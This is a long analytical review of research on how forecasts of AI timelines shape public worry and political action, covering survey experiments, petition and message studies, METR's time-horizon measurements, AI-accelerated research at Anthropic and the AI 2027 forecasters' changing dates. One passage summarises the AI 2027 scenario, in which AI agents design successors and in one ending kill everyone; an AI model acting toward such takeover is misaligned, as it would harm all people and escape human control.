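The difference between the effects of the 2026 and 2060 forecasts may be due to chance. Suppose that 40% of the control group were worried about their jobs, compared with 44% of those who read the 2026 forecast and 46% of those who read the 2060 one. (These figures are invented.) With about 610 people in each group, a difference from the control group has to be larger than about 5.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the 2060 forecast passes that test, but the two forecasts differ from each other by just 2 points, which could easily be luck. ScienceBlog's *Yawning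 to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* said that the 2060 forecast "actually generated more worry" than the 2026 one, but a significant result for one date and a non-significant result for another don't establish that. Comparing three forecasts with one control group also raises the probability that at least one comparison on a given question looks significant by luck alone, to as high as one in seven.

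According to ScienceBlog, the question asked about job loss within the next decade. If that is right, a forecast for 2060 gave respondents no reason to worry more if they took it literally. Those who did worry more were probably reacting to the list of threatened professions and paying little attention to the year. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe's respondents also seemed indifferent to dates.

The suggestion that people found 2026 unbelievable also fits poorly with other surveys. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, the median American thought AGI was two years away. Someone who already expected AGI by then would have no reason to worry more after reading a forecast of 2026. People might expect something called AGI within two years and still not believe that it will replace nurses. But worry would stay the same whether readers rejected the forecast or already believed it, and these two explanations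 have opposite implications for a campaigner.

### What the experiment could have missed

A sample of 2,440 sounds large, but the question about dates depends on comparisons between groups a quarter of that size. Researchers usually want a study to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a yes/no answer, the smallest difference that meets this standard is roughly:

smallest reliable difference = 2.8 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂ )

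Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares answering yes in the two groups, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. The 2.8 is the usual 1.96 for a 95% test plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection. With 610 people per group and answers near 50%, the formula gives 8 points. If reading 2026 instead of 2060 raised the share of people who were worried by 4 points, the chance of detecting it in this study would have been only about 30%. Four per cent of American adults is about ten million people, enough to matter a great deal to a campaign.

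The pooled comparison, of 1,830 people against 610, can reliably detect a difference of about 6.5 points or more. This may partly explain why the experiment detected a general effect of forecasts but not an effect of their dates. These figures are only a guide, because rating scales and statistical adjustment can improve sensitivity somewhat. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a 12-point difference between two dates, so it provides good evidence against a large effect but little evidence about a small one.

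A more serious problem is that the texts hardly changed what people expected. According to UC Merced's press release, respondents thought automation might come somewhat sooner after reading about it, but the forecasts did not meaningfully alter their views on when jobs would go. Suppose that one reader in five really adopted the earlier date, and that worry rose by 20 points among those readers. The whole group would then show a rise of only 4 points, which the study would probably miss. What Menon and Zhang measured was the effect of *being told* a date, and the effect of coming to believe one could be much larger. (Hinton and Bengio came to believe theirs.)

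Campaigners can take only limited comfort from this, because telling people a date is what campaigners are able to do.

The experiment also can't distinguish resignation from indifference. Witte's model predicts higher concern with no change in policy views among frightened people who see no remedy. But the same pattern would appear if people worried slightly more and didn't connect the worry with government. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test other psychological pathways, such as how credible respondents found the experts.

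Someone should repeat the study with new dates, now that 2026 has arrived. Readers may also respond differently today. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a later poll by the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years. No newer published experiment seems to have varied the date. In June 2026, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a survey of 1,500 people who watch a video about technology that replaces workers, technology that makes workers more productive, or an unrelated topic. They had not posted results at that time. Another registered trial, *Anticipating AI*, concerns beliefs about technological progress and decisions about what to learn, but its organisers are keeping design details secret so that participants don't learn them.

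### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

Some critics argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, another read about present harms, and a third read about benefits, while a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

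The catastrophe headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is about the same as one reader in four moving up one point. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms did not fall. They rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, though the evidence for a rise was weaker in the third. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

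One result favours the critics. In the second experiment, catastrophe headlines lowered the rated *impact* of immediate harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, a finding on the border of statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11. Calculated from its p-value, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.18 to a rise of about 0.40, which is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the earlier one. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

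Their participants came from Prolific, whose users seem to find AI less threatening than other Americans do. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups valid, though the effects might differ in size among people who were more worried to begin with. A bigger limitation is that respondents can rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas newspapers and legislatures have limited space and time and must choose between issues. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about institutions, saying that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

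### Which harms do people say would move them?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction headlines are a poor way to start a movement, even if they can raise concern about extinction. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They openly aim to mobilise the public in favour of AI regulation, and they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They therefore have no obvious motive to find that such warnings fail with everyone else, but they are recommending a strategy as well as reporting a test.

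A survey in October 2025 showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, so they can't rate all of them highly.

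Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and existential risk last. All three messages about children also did consistently well. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The point about growth bears on timelines, because readers who can't picture AI speeding up its own development will find it unrealistic that a scenario reaches superhuman AI in a couple of years. This explanation is close to Menon and Zhang's guess about the 2026 forecast and is just as untested, because the ranking exercise shows which messages people preferred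 but not why.

The ranking also has no zero point, so a message can finish last and still persuade people who would otherwise have done nothing. The study had no control group and didn't require participants to take any action. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can also lower a whole theme's score. This happened with mental health, where a message about an AI therapist pulled the average well down.

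In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is consistent with the work of Van Zomeren and colleagues, since someone who treats losing her job as a private problem has no group that shares her grievance, however much she worries. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that focus groups held in July and August 2026 responded best to a sequence that began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and only then moved on to future catastrophe.

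### Who signs the petition?

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring action in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement about automation and AI by an imaginary politician, while a control group read none. An optimistic version predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology, a pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and a balanced version combined the two. Everyone could then choose one of three petitions matching these versions and, at the end of the survey, follow a link to sign it on Change.org.

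In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. So a short text can shift views on policy. Menon and Zhang may have found no shift because they asked about particular measures, or because their text didn't include a politician with a plan. Their groups may also have been too small, since with 610 people in each, an effect of 6.7 points would have reached statistical significance only about two times in three.

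Almost 43% of respondents said they intended to sign a petition, and about 3% did. Some of the rest presumably lost interest when they had to leave the survey for another website, but any campaign loses supporters in much the same way. The gap is a good reason not to treat "I would take action" in a poll as a forecast of what people will do.

The politician's statements didn't increase engagement either. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduced mobilisation overall, and they estimate that reading the optimistic or balanced statement lowered willingness to sign by about 3 points. Both statements included a promise to act, which may have made a petition seem less necessary, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. Among people who did sign, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

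### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, answered objections from Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for another 35, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous polls of the audience at the start and end. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

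About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both polls. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer twice, while 29 went up and 6 went down. Newcomers to the subject moved most:

| Earlier exposure to the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
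| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience was unusual. Its median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range, while the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had said 5%. The Harvard question assumed unimpeded development, which would tend to raise the answers, but people who attend an evening event for a book with that title are also likely to take its argument seriously already. Beforehand, 93% agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority, which left almost no room for a rise. The result may apply to people who are willing to listen for an hour, but campaigners can't use it to predict how the general public would respond.

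The result has other problems even for that audience. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first poll, and if they were less impressed than those who stayed to answer the second, the reported average rise is too high. The question about earlier exposure came after the event, so people who had just changed their minds might have underestimated how much they knew before. The speaker was also one of the two people reporting the result, although the paper states most of its limitations plainly.

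Kestin and Soares did not ask when attendees expected superhuman AI, or whether they later wrote to a politician or joined a group.

### One short text and years of news

A major strength of most of these studies is that they assigned participants at random. When Hoes and Gilardi's readers rated catastrophe as more possible than the control group did, the headlines were almost certainly the cause. When worry rises in a national poll after a month of frightening news, it is less certain that the news caused the increase.

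But none of the control groups was isolated from earlier AI news. By March 2024, Menon and Zhang's respondents, including those who saw no forecast in the survey, had lived through sixteen months of ChatGPT, the open letters and many confident predictions. The experiment measured the effect of one more forecast. If earlier news had already influenced most of the people whom a date could influence, a small effect in 2024 is compatible with a large effect in the preceding year.

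A text can also have a larger effect in a survey experiment than it would in a newspaper. Participants are asked to read it, see no rebuttal, and answer questions within minutes. Outside a survey, many people never see the forecast, and those who do may forget it within days.

A ten-minute experiment can't reproduce the effect of hearing forecasts repeatedly over several years, which could strengthen or weaken people's belief in them. Someone who hears about AGI by 2030 from a newspaper, then her nephew, and then her employer may become more convinced than she would by reading a paragraph in a survey. She may also learn of actual events, such as a colleague's redundancy or a serious accident. But if she hears that AI will take her job by 2026 and still has it in 2027, she may ignore the next date.

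Menon and Zhang recommend surveying the same people repeatedly, according to ScienceBlog. This could show whether people become more worried after their expected dates move earlier, although a new product might cause both changes. Researchers could address that by sending a random subset of participants a monthly summary of expert forecasts for a year, then counting who signs a petition, donates or writes to a representative. Such an experiment would be slow and fairly expensive, and nobody appears to have tried it with AI timelines.

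## 2025 and 2026: whose expected dates moved

Timelines shortened in 2025 and 2026, but only for some groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and probably the best-known forecaster of imminent AGI, moved his expected dates later during 2025, then made them much earlier in 2026. AI researchers gave an earlier date in AI Impacts' fourth survey than in its third. The volunteers on Metaculus gave almost the same date in July 2026 as at the end of 2023. No pollster appears to have asked the public for an AGI date repeatedly over those two years, so it is unclear whether the public's expected date moved.

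### The length of a task

Kokotajlo and others who revised their dates relied heavily on METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon answer nearly every question on most tests correctly, so researchers write harder tests, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. In 2025 METR avoided this problem by grading tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person, from a second to about eight hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts.

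METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put that length at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for its GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. In the January figures, the length doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. At the faster rate it grows 17-fold in a year, and at the slower rate less than fourfold.

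METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, a limit that models reached in the spring of 2026. A correction that March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. Success half the time is also a low standard. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at the 50% standard but only 27 minutes when METR required success 80% of the time, about the same as for older models.

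A time horizon isn't a date for AGI either. Second Thoughts complained that many readers had taken METR's first trend line as confirmation that AGI would come within five years, although the study contained little evidence about AGI. To derive a date from the trend, a forecaster has to decide what length of task would amount to AGI, if any would, and whether the trend will continue until AI reaches that length.

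### AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasters also revised their dates because AI was doing more of the research on AI. If AI systems help build their successors, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and a forecaster who only extends the old trend will predict too late a date. Anthropic, using its own models as raters, reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

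Outsiders could hardly check such claims until METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the benchmark result behind this estimate, 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

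The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential material, and by METR's account it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment more than they should.

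In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated an even larger effect, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight. Such a large gain also seems hard to reconcile with the company's models improving only twice as fast, unless something else, such as computing power for experiments, was holding researchers back. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

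The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The case for a steady acceleration depends on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz adds that the report led many observers to expect earlier dates, though he had already made his own large revision.

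### The authors of AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In it, AI agents take over programming and then AI research by 2027. They design better and better successors, in what forecasters call an intelligence explosion, and in one ending the AIs kill everyone in 2030. It reached an unusually wide audience for a forecast, and US Vice President JD Vance mentioned it in an interview that May. The neuroscientist Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction.

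Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. The median can be later than the most likely year because a forecaster also gives some probability to dates far in the future. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, an earlier step in the scenario, was 2030.

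Both men then moved their dates later. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, partly because the team had found mistakes in its model. By the end of the year, Kokotajlo expected an "automated coder" in late 2029 and Lifland expected one in early 2032. They define this as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Guardian covered the change, and HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays its article, has a headline saying that the expert had changed his mind. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian that many other people had also moved their dates later during 2025 as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

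Three months later the two forecasters reversed course. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected and had become popular, with Anthropic's Claude Code earning over $2.5 billion a year by February. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time for METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

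Small changes of this kind can move a date by years. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes in November 2025, the 80% horizon has to double 13.7 times to reach three years of work and 12.1 times to reach one. At 5.5 months per doubling, it reaches three years in early 2032. At 4 months per doubling, it reaches one year at the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's own dates were earlier because growth accelerates in his model, but the calculation shows that a judgment about what an automated coder needs can matter as much as new data.

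The AI Futures Project itself was uneasy about this method, and in August 2026 it added others. The one it preferred starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to 20. The simple version of the model assumes that the uplift minus one, which is the gain over working without AI, doubles every five months:

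months until an automated coder = 5 × log₂( (20 − 1) / (2 − 1) ) ≈ 21

That gives about May 2028. The date depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of about 4, which would bring the date to autumn 2027. A METR study found values as low as 1.04, which would put it in spring 2030. However, METR thought its study underestimated the effect because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The three methods the group used in August agreed closely, and its forecasts became only slightly earlier.

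Five days after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029.

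| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| End of 2025 | late 2029 (automated coder) | early 2032 (automated coder) |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 (automated coder) | mid-2030 (automated coder) |
| November 2026 | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) |

The table's rows are only roughly comparable because their milestones differ. The size of the change also depends on the starting date. Kokotajlo's expected date moved about a year between April 2025 and November 2026, but two years or more counting from the end of 2025.

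The November revision may be too large. Lifland and colleagues took from METR's report that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of so large a factor by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. Such a surprising result is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model, particularly when the evidence for it is mostly secret. If Anthropic's true acceleration were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and AI were responsible for 80% of it, the factor would be about 1.24. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but these relied largely on Anthropic's data too. They warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors.

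When the group graded *AI 2027* in August 2026, it found that AI had progressed at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Its biggest error was about public attention to AI, which it had expected to rise along with AI's abilities. The survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase. The group suspects, perhaps rightly, that the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed to it to be getting much more public attention than a year before.

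### A later date and a shorter wait

Metaculus forecasters can move their dates later for one definition of AGI and earlier for another, because the site has two long-running questions. One is about "weakly general AI", and the other is about the "first general AI system", a harder standard that includes a test of robotics. The August 2025 date for weakly general AI in the table is calculated from the predicted wait.

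| Question | Date given in August 2025 | Wait from then | Date given in July 2026 | Wait from then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | about March 2027 | 1.6 years | August 2028 | 2.1 years |
| First general AI system | July 2032 | 6.9 years | October 2032 | 6.2 years |

For the harder question the date moved three months later, yet the wait became about eight months shorter, because eleven months had passed. The two measures are related by simple subtraction:

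change in the wait = change in the date − time that has passed

The wait for an event stays the same only if its expected date moves later by one year every year. The expected date for weakly general AI moved later by more than that, so the wait for it grew.

Both descriptions are accurate. The expected date changes only when forecasters change their minds, perhaps because they have learned something, but the wait can shorten simply because time passes. The wait may matter more for worry. Someone who has believed since 2023 that AGI will arrive in 2032 now has six years to prepare instead of nine, even though her forecast has not changed. If she has become more worried for that reason, a researcher who looked only for changes in forecasts would miss the cause.

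The Metaculus date for the harder question has barely moved for years. It was August 2032 in December 2023, if the Sentience Institute's figure refers to the same question, and *When Will AI Transform Society?* gives it as 2031 in April 2025. Sarma and colleagues cite the change in Metaculus's AGI dates, from fifty years away to about five, as part of the evidence that timelines have shortened. That fairly describes the longer period, but most of the change came before 2024. Anyone who says that Metaculus forecasters have brought their date forward since then is probably thinking of the remaining wait, which shrinks as time passes even if the date stays the same.

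The expected date for the easier milestone moved later while AI systems were improving quickly. One possible reason is that such a question resolves only when one system passes a fixed list of tests, which nobody is obliged to run. A forecaster might then move her date later because she expects the testing to be delayed, without lowering her opinion of AI.

### Experts with later dates

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would arrive. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, both assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

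The Institute's demanding definition, which compares AI to the 90th-percentile professional, can't explain why its panel's dates are so much later than the AI 2027 team's. That team sets a higher standard of ability, defining AGI as AI at least as good as *top* experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland's median for that in April 2026 was about mid-2033, some sixteen years before the panel's. The Institute also limits cost and requires the panel to agree, and either condition could delay the date by a few years. Most of the gap presumably reflects a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The Institute has itself suggested, from recent benchmark results, that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

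AI Impacts' fourth survey shows a clearer change, because the question was the same as before. The researchers' date for HLMI moved from 2047 in the 2023 survey to 2042, and the wait fell from 24 years to 18. But they answered in December 2024, before METR had found any model with a time horizon as long as an hour, and before *AI 2027*, the coding agents of 2026 and METR's findings about Anthropic. By the time AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026, the answers were nearly two years old and the AI 2027 team had changed its dates several times, so 2042 may not reflect what researchers thought by then. The next survey could show a much earlier date, or that most researchers had not changed their minds.

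### What does the public expect?

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 American adults whether AI was developing faster than they had expected. Interviewers called random phone numbers, so the sample was better than in most AI polls. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 51% said faster, 38% about as fast and 8% slower, with a margin of error of 3.3 points.

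This is the best evidence that many Americans have noticed the pace of AI, but it doesn't measure what they had expected. Someone who thought chatbots would never write a decent letter could answer "faster" and still believe AGI will never come. Someone who expected AGI in 2027 could answer "about as fast" and be much more alarmed. The question also has no earlier results to compare with, so it can't show whether surprise is growing.

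The groups who were more surprised by the pace of AI were often more worried too. Among women, 56% said AI was moving faster than they expected and 44% were very concerned about it, compared with 45% and 32% of men. Democrats were ahead of Republicans on both questions, by 7 points on pace and 21 on concern. This pattern is consistent with surprise causing worry, but the parties differ in many other ways, and the much larger gap in concern suggests that something besides the pace is involved. Comparing surprised and unsurprised people within the same party would be a better test.

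YouGov comes closest to tracking expectations over time. Twice a year it asks Americans whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) recommends this series, along with one on fear of automation, because comparable long-run data on AI opinion are rare. But YouGov doesn't ask when this will happen, so its results could stay the same even if the public's timelines halved. Someone who moved their expected date from 2080 to 2035 would answer yes both times.

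The Swedish survey did ask for dates, but only once, between June and October 2024. Its researchers invited a random sample of 4,046 adults and received 1,026 answers. They asked about several possible effects of AI, and let people say that each would never happen:

| What AI might lead to | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major increase in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% |
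| Machines that do all jobs as well as humans | 13% | 15% | 72% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 25% | 66% |

The paper's discussion gives 12% for machines that do all jobs within ten years, but the figures in its own table add up to 13%. About twice as many Swedes expected mass unemployment within ten years as expected machines that could do every job, so for many of them the danger to jobs did not depend on AGI. More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence at some point than expected machines that could do all jobs. This is probably because people took "all jobs" very literally or answered each question without much thought for the others, though some may believe that a superintelligence could still be bad at physical work such as plumbing.

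Among the minority of Swedes who expected AGI at all, the median answer was 11 to 15 years away, earlier than AI Impacts' date for HLMI. The paper's abstract is therefore misleading when it says that the public projected AGI more than twenty years away. The main division in Sweden was between people who gave a date and people who said never. Swedes who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to put superintelligence slightly later, which is weak evidence against the idea that people would expect it sooner if they knew more.

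The Swedish figures can't be compared with American ones to show a trend, because the Future of Life Institute's later poll covered a different country and asked about a lower milestone, expert-level AI. The Sentience Institute's surveys asked the public about sentient AI in 2021 and 2023, so they don't cover 2025 or 2026. The claim that the public expects AGI sooner is therefore still a guess. The Forecasting Research Institute could supply the missing series if it keeps asking the members of the public on its panel for a date in the same words.

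### Why do the dates differ so much?

Definitions account for some of the differences. An automated coder only has to replace software engineers, while HLMI has to be able to do every task, and the "first general AI system" on Metaculus needs some skill with physical objects. A forecaster could expect the first in 2028 and the others in the 2030s or 2040s without contradiction. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows that definitions don't account for all the differences. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

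A forecast's conditions are easier to overlook. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and its November dates are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives the superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and 10% if somebody does. If she thinks there is a 40% chance of a slowdown, her overall probability is 40% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), so her overall median lies after 2027. If company leaders' calls to slow down then persuaded her that a slowdown was likely, her overall median could move later in the same month that her conditional median moved earlier. A newspaper that left out the condition would report only the move to an earlier date.

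The forecasts also depend on who makes them. The AI Futures Project is a handful of forecasters who study AI full time, believe that it may kill everyone, and openly want companies to pause. These views don't make them wrong, and they published later dates in 2025 even though this was inconvenient for their cause, but they don't represent any wider group. Metaculus depends on volunteers who enjoy forecasting. AI Impacts' survey probably includes too few staff from the leading companies, who are the most likely to have seen unreleased models and also have the most to gain if people believe AGI is near.

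## 2025 to June 2026: private worry and organised campaigns

Some people who came to expect human-level AI within a few years left university, changed careers or stopped saving for retirement. Some joined campaigns to stop companies from building it. The personal stories come from interviews and online posts, mostly by people already in AI safety circles, so they don't show how common these reactions are.

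### Studies, savings and family

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 but later left. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes, as Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* reports. Blair now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement, and has no plans to go back. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had served in the AI safety club there, sympathised with leaving for career reasons. He thought AGI might be four years away, and that if AI will automate someone's career by 2030, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career".

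The most direct account of distress is in *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum from before 2025. One person's timeline had shortened by about twenty years within a few months. They compared it to "receiving a terminal diagnosis", and began counselling and took antidepressants, which helped. They also spent more on enjoying life, threw more parties, moved their career into AI and donated only to work on extinction risk. Another participant was spending two-thirds of their time in San Francisco while their spouse and child were in Boston. With the 30-year timeline they had held in 2019, they would probably have settled in Boston.

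Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't pay into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around, according to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), an article in The Atlantic. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, another forum post, proposes a less drastic rule:

retirement saving = normal saving × chance that transformative AI has *not* arrived by retirement

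Suppose our bookkeeper would normally save $500 a month and sees a 60% chance of transformative AI before she retires. Under this rule she would save $200. The rule makes sense if money will be useless after transformative AI, either because everyone is dead or because everyone is rich. If AI instead takes her job and the government doesn't replace her income, she will need her savings even more. The post mentions that some people advise saving more than usual for this or similar reasons.

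A person can also stop saving out of optimism. Elon Musk has said that retirement savings "won't matter" because AI will create abundance, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. Musk and Soares give the same advice for opposite reasons, so researchers can't tell from a person's savings alone whether they are worried about AI.

These cases support the first step in the campaigners' argument, that an expected date leads to worry. The forum participant became distressed within months of revising their date. But reporters look for students who dropped out, and a thread about the effects of short timelines attracts people who have felt them. Nobody seems to have counted the people who revised their dates just as much but changed nothing else.

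It is less clear whether such people then turn to politics. *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event*, also in The Atlantic, describes true believers in imminent AGI who think politics and current events hardly matter because the world is about to change anyway. Yet Blair went to work for a safety organisation, and the forum participant changed careers and gave money. Expecting AGI soon may draw people into AI campaigning while making them lose interest in other political issues.

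### Anxiety questionnaires have no dates

Larger groups have answered psychologists' questions about AI anxiety, but those questions are mainly about the technology itself and work. The AI Anxiety Scale has four parts, and Li and Huang (2020) give a broader list of eight anxieties, including privacy, bias and existential risk. With either one, a person can report fear of what AI will do without indicating when she expects it.

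Campaigns that focus on jobs may not be addressing the anxieties linked to negative attitudes to AI. Kaya, Aydin and colleagues (2024) measured AI anxiety and attitudes to AI in 350 people in Turkey, whose average age was 24, using the AI Anxiety Scale for the former. People who were more anxious about learning to use AI, or about humanlike machines, had more negative attitudes. Anxiety about job replacement did not significantly predict attitudes once the analysis included the other factors. The sample was small, young and three-quarters female, and a correlation can't show whether anxiety causes the attitude or the reverse.

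*AI and the Future of Work* (King's College London, 2026) reports a larger survey from Britain that covers both worry about AI and what people did about it. In April 2026, the polling company Opinium surveyed four groups: 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over, 1,002 people in Britain aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 employers. Of the general public, 41% agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI". This is closer to a measure of distress than Pew's question about concern and excitement, but it doesn't show how often people think about AI.

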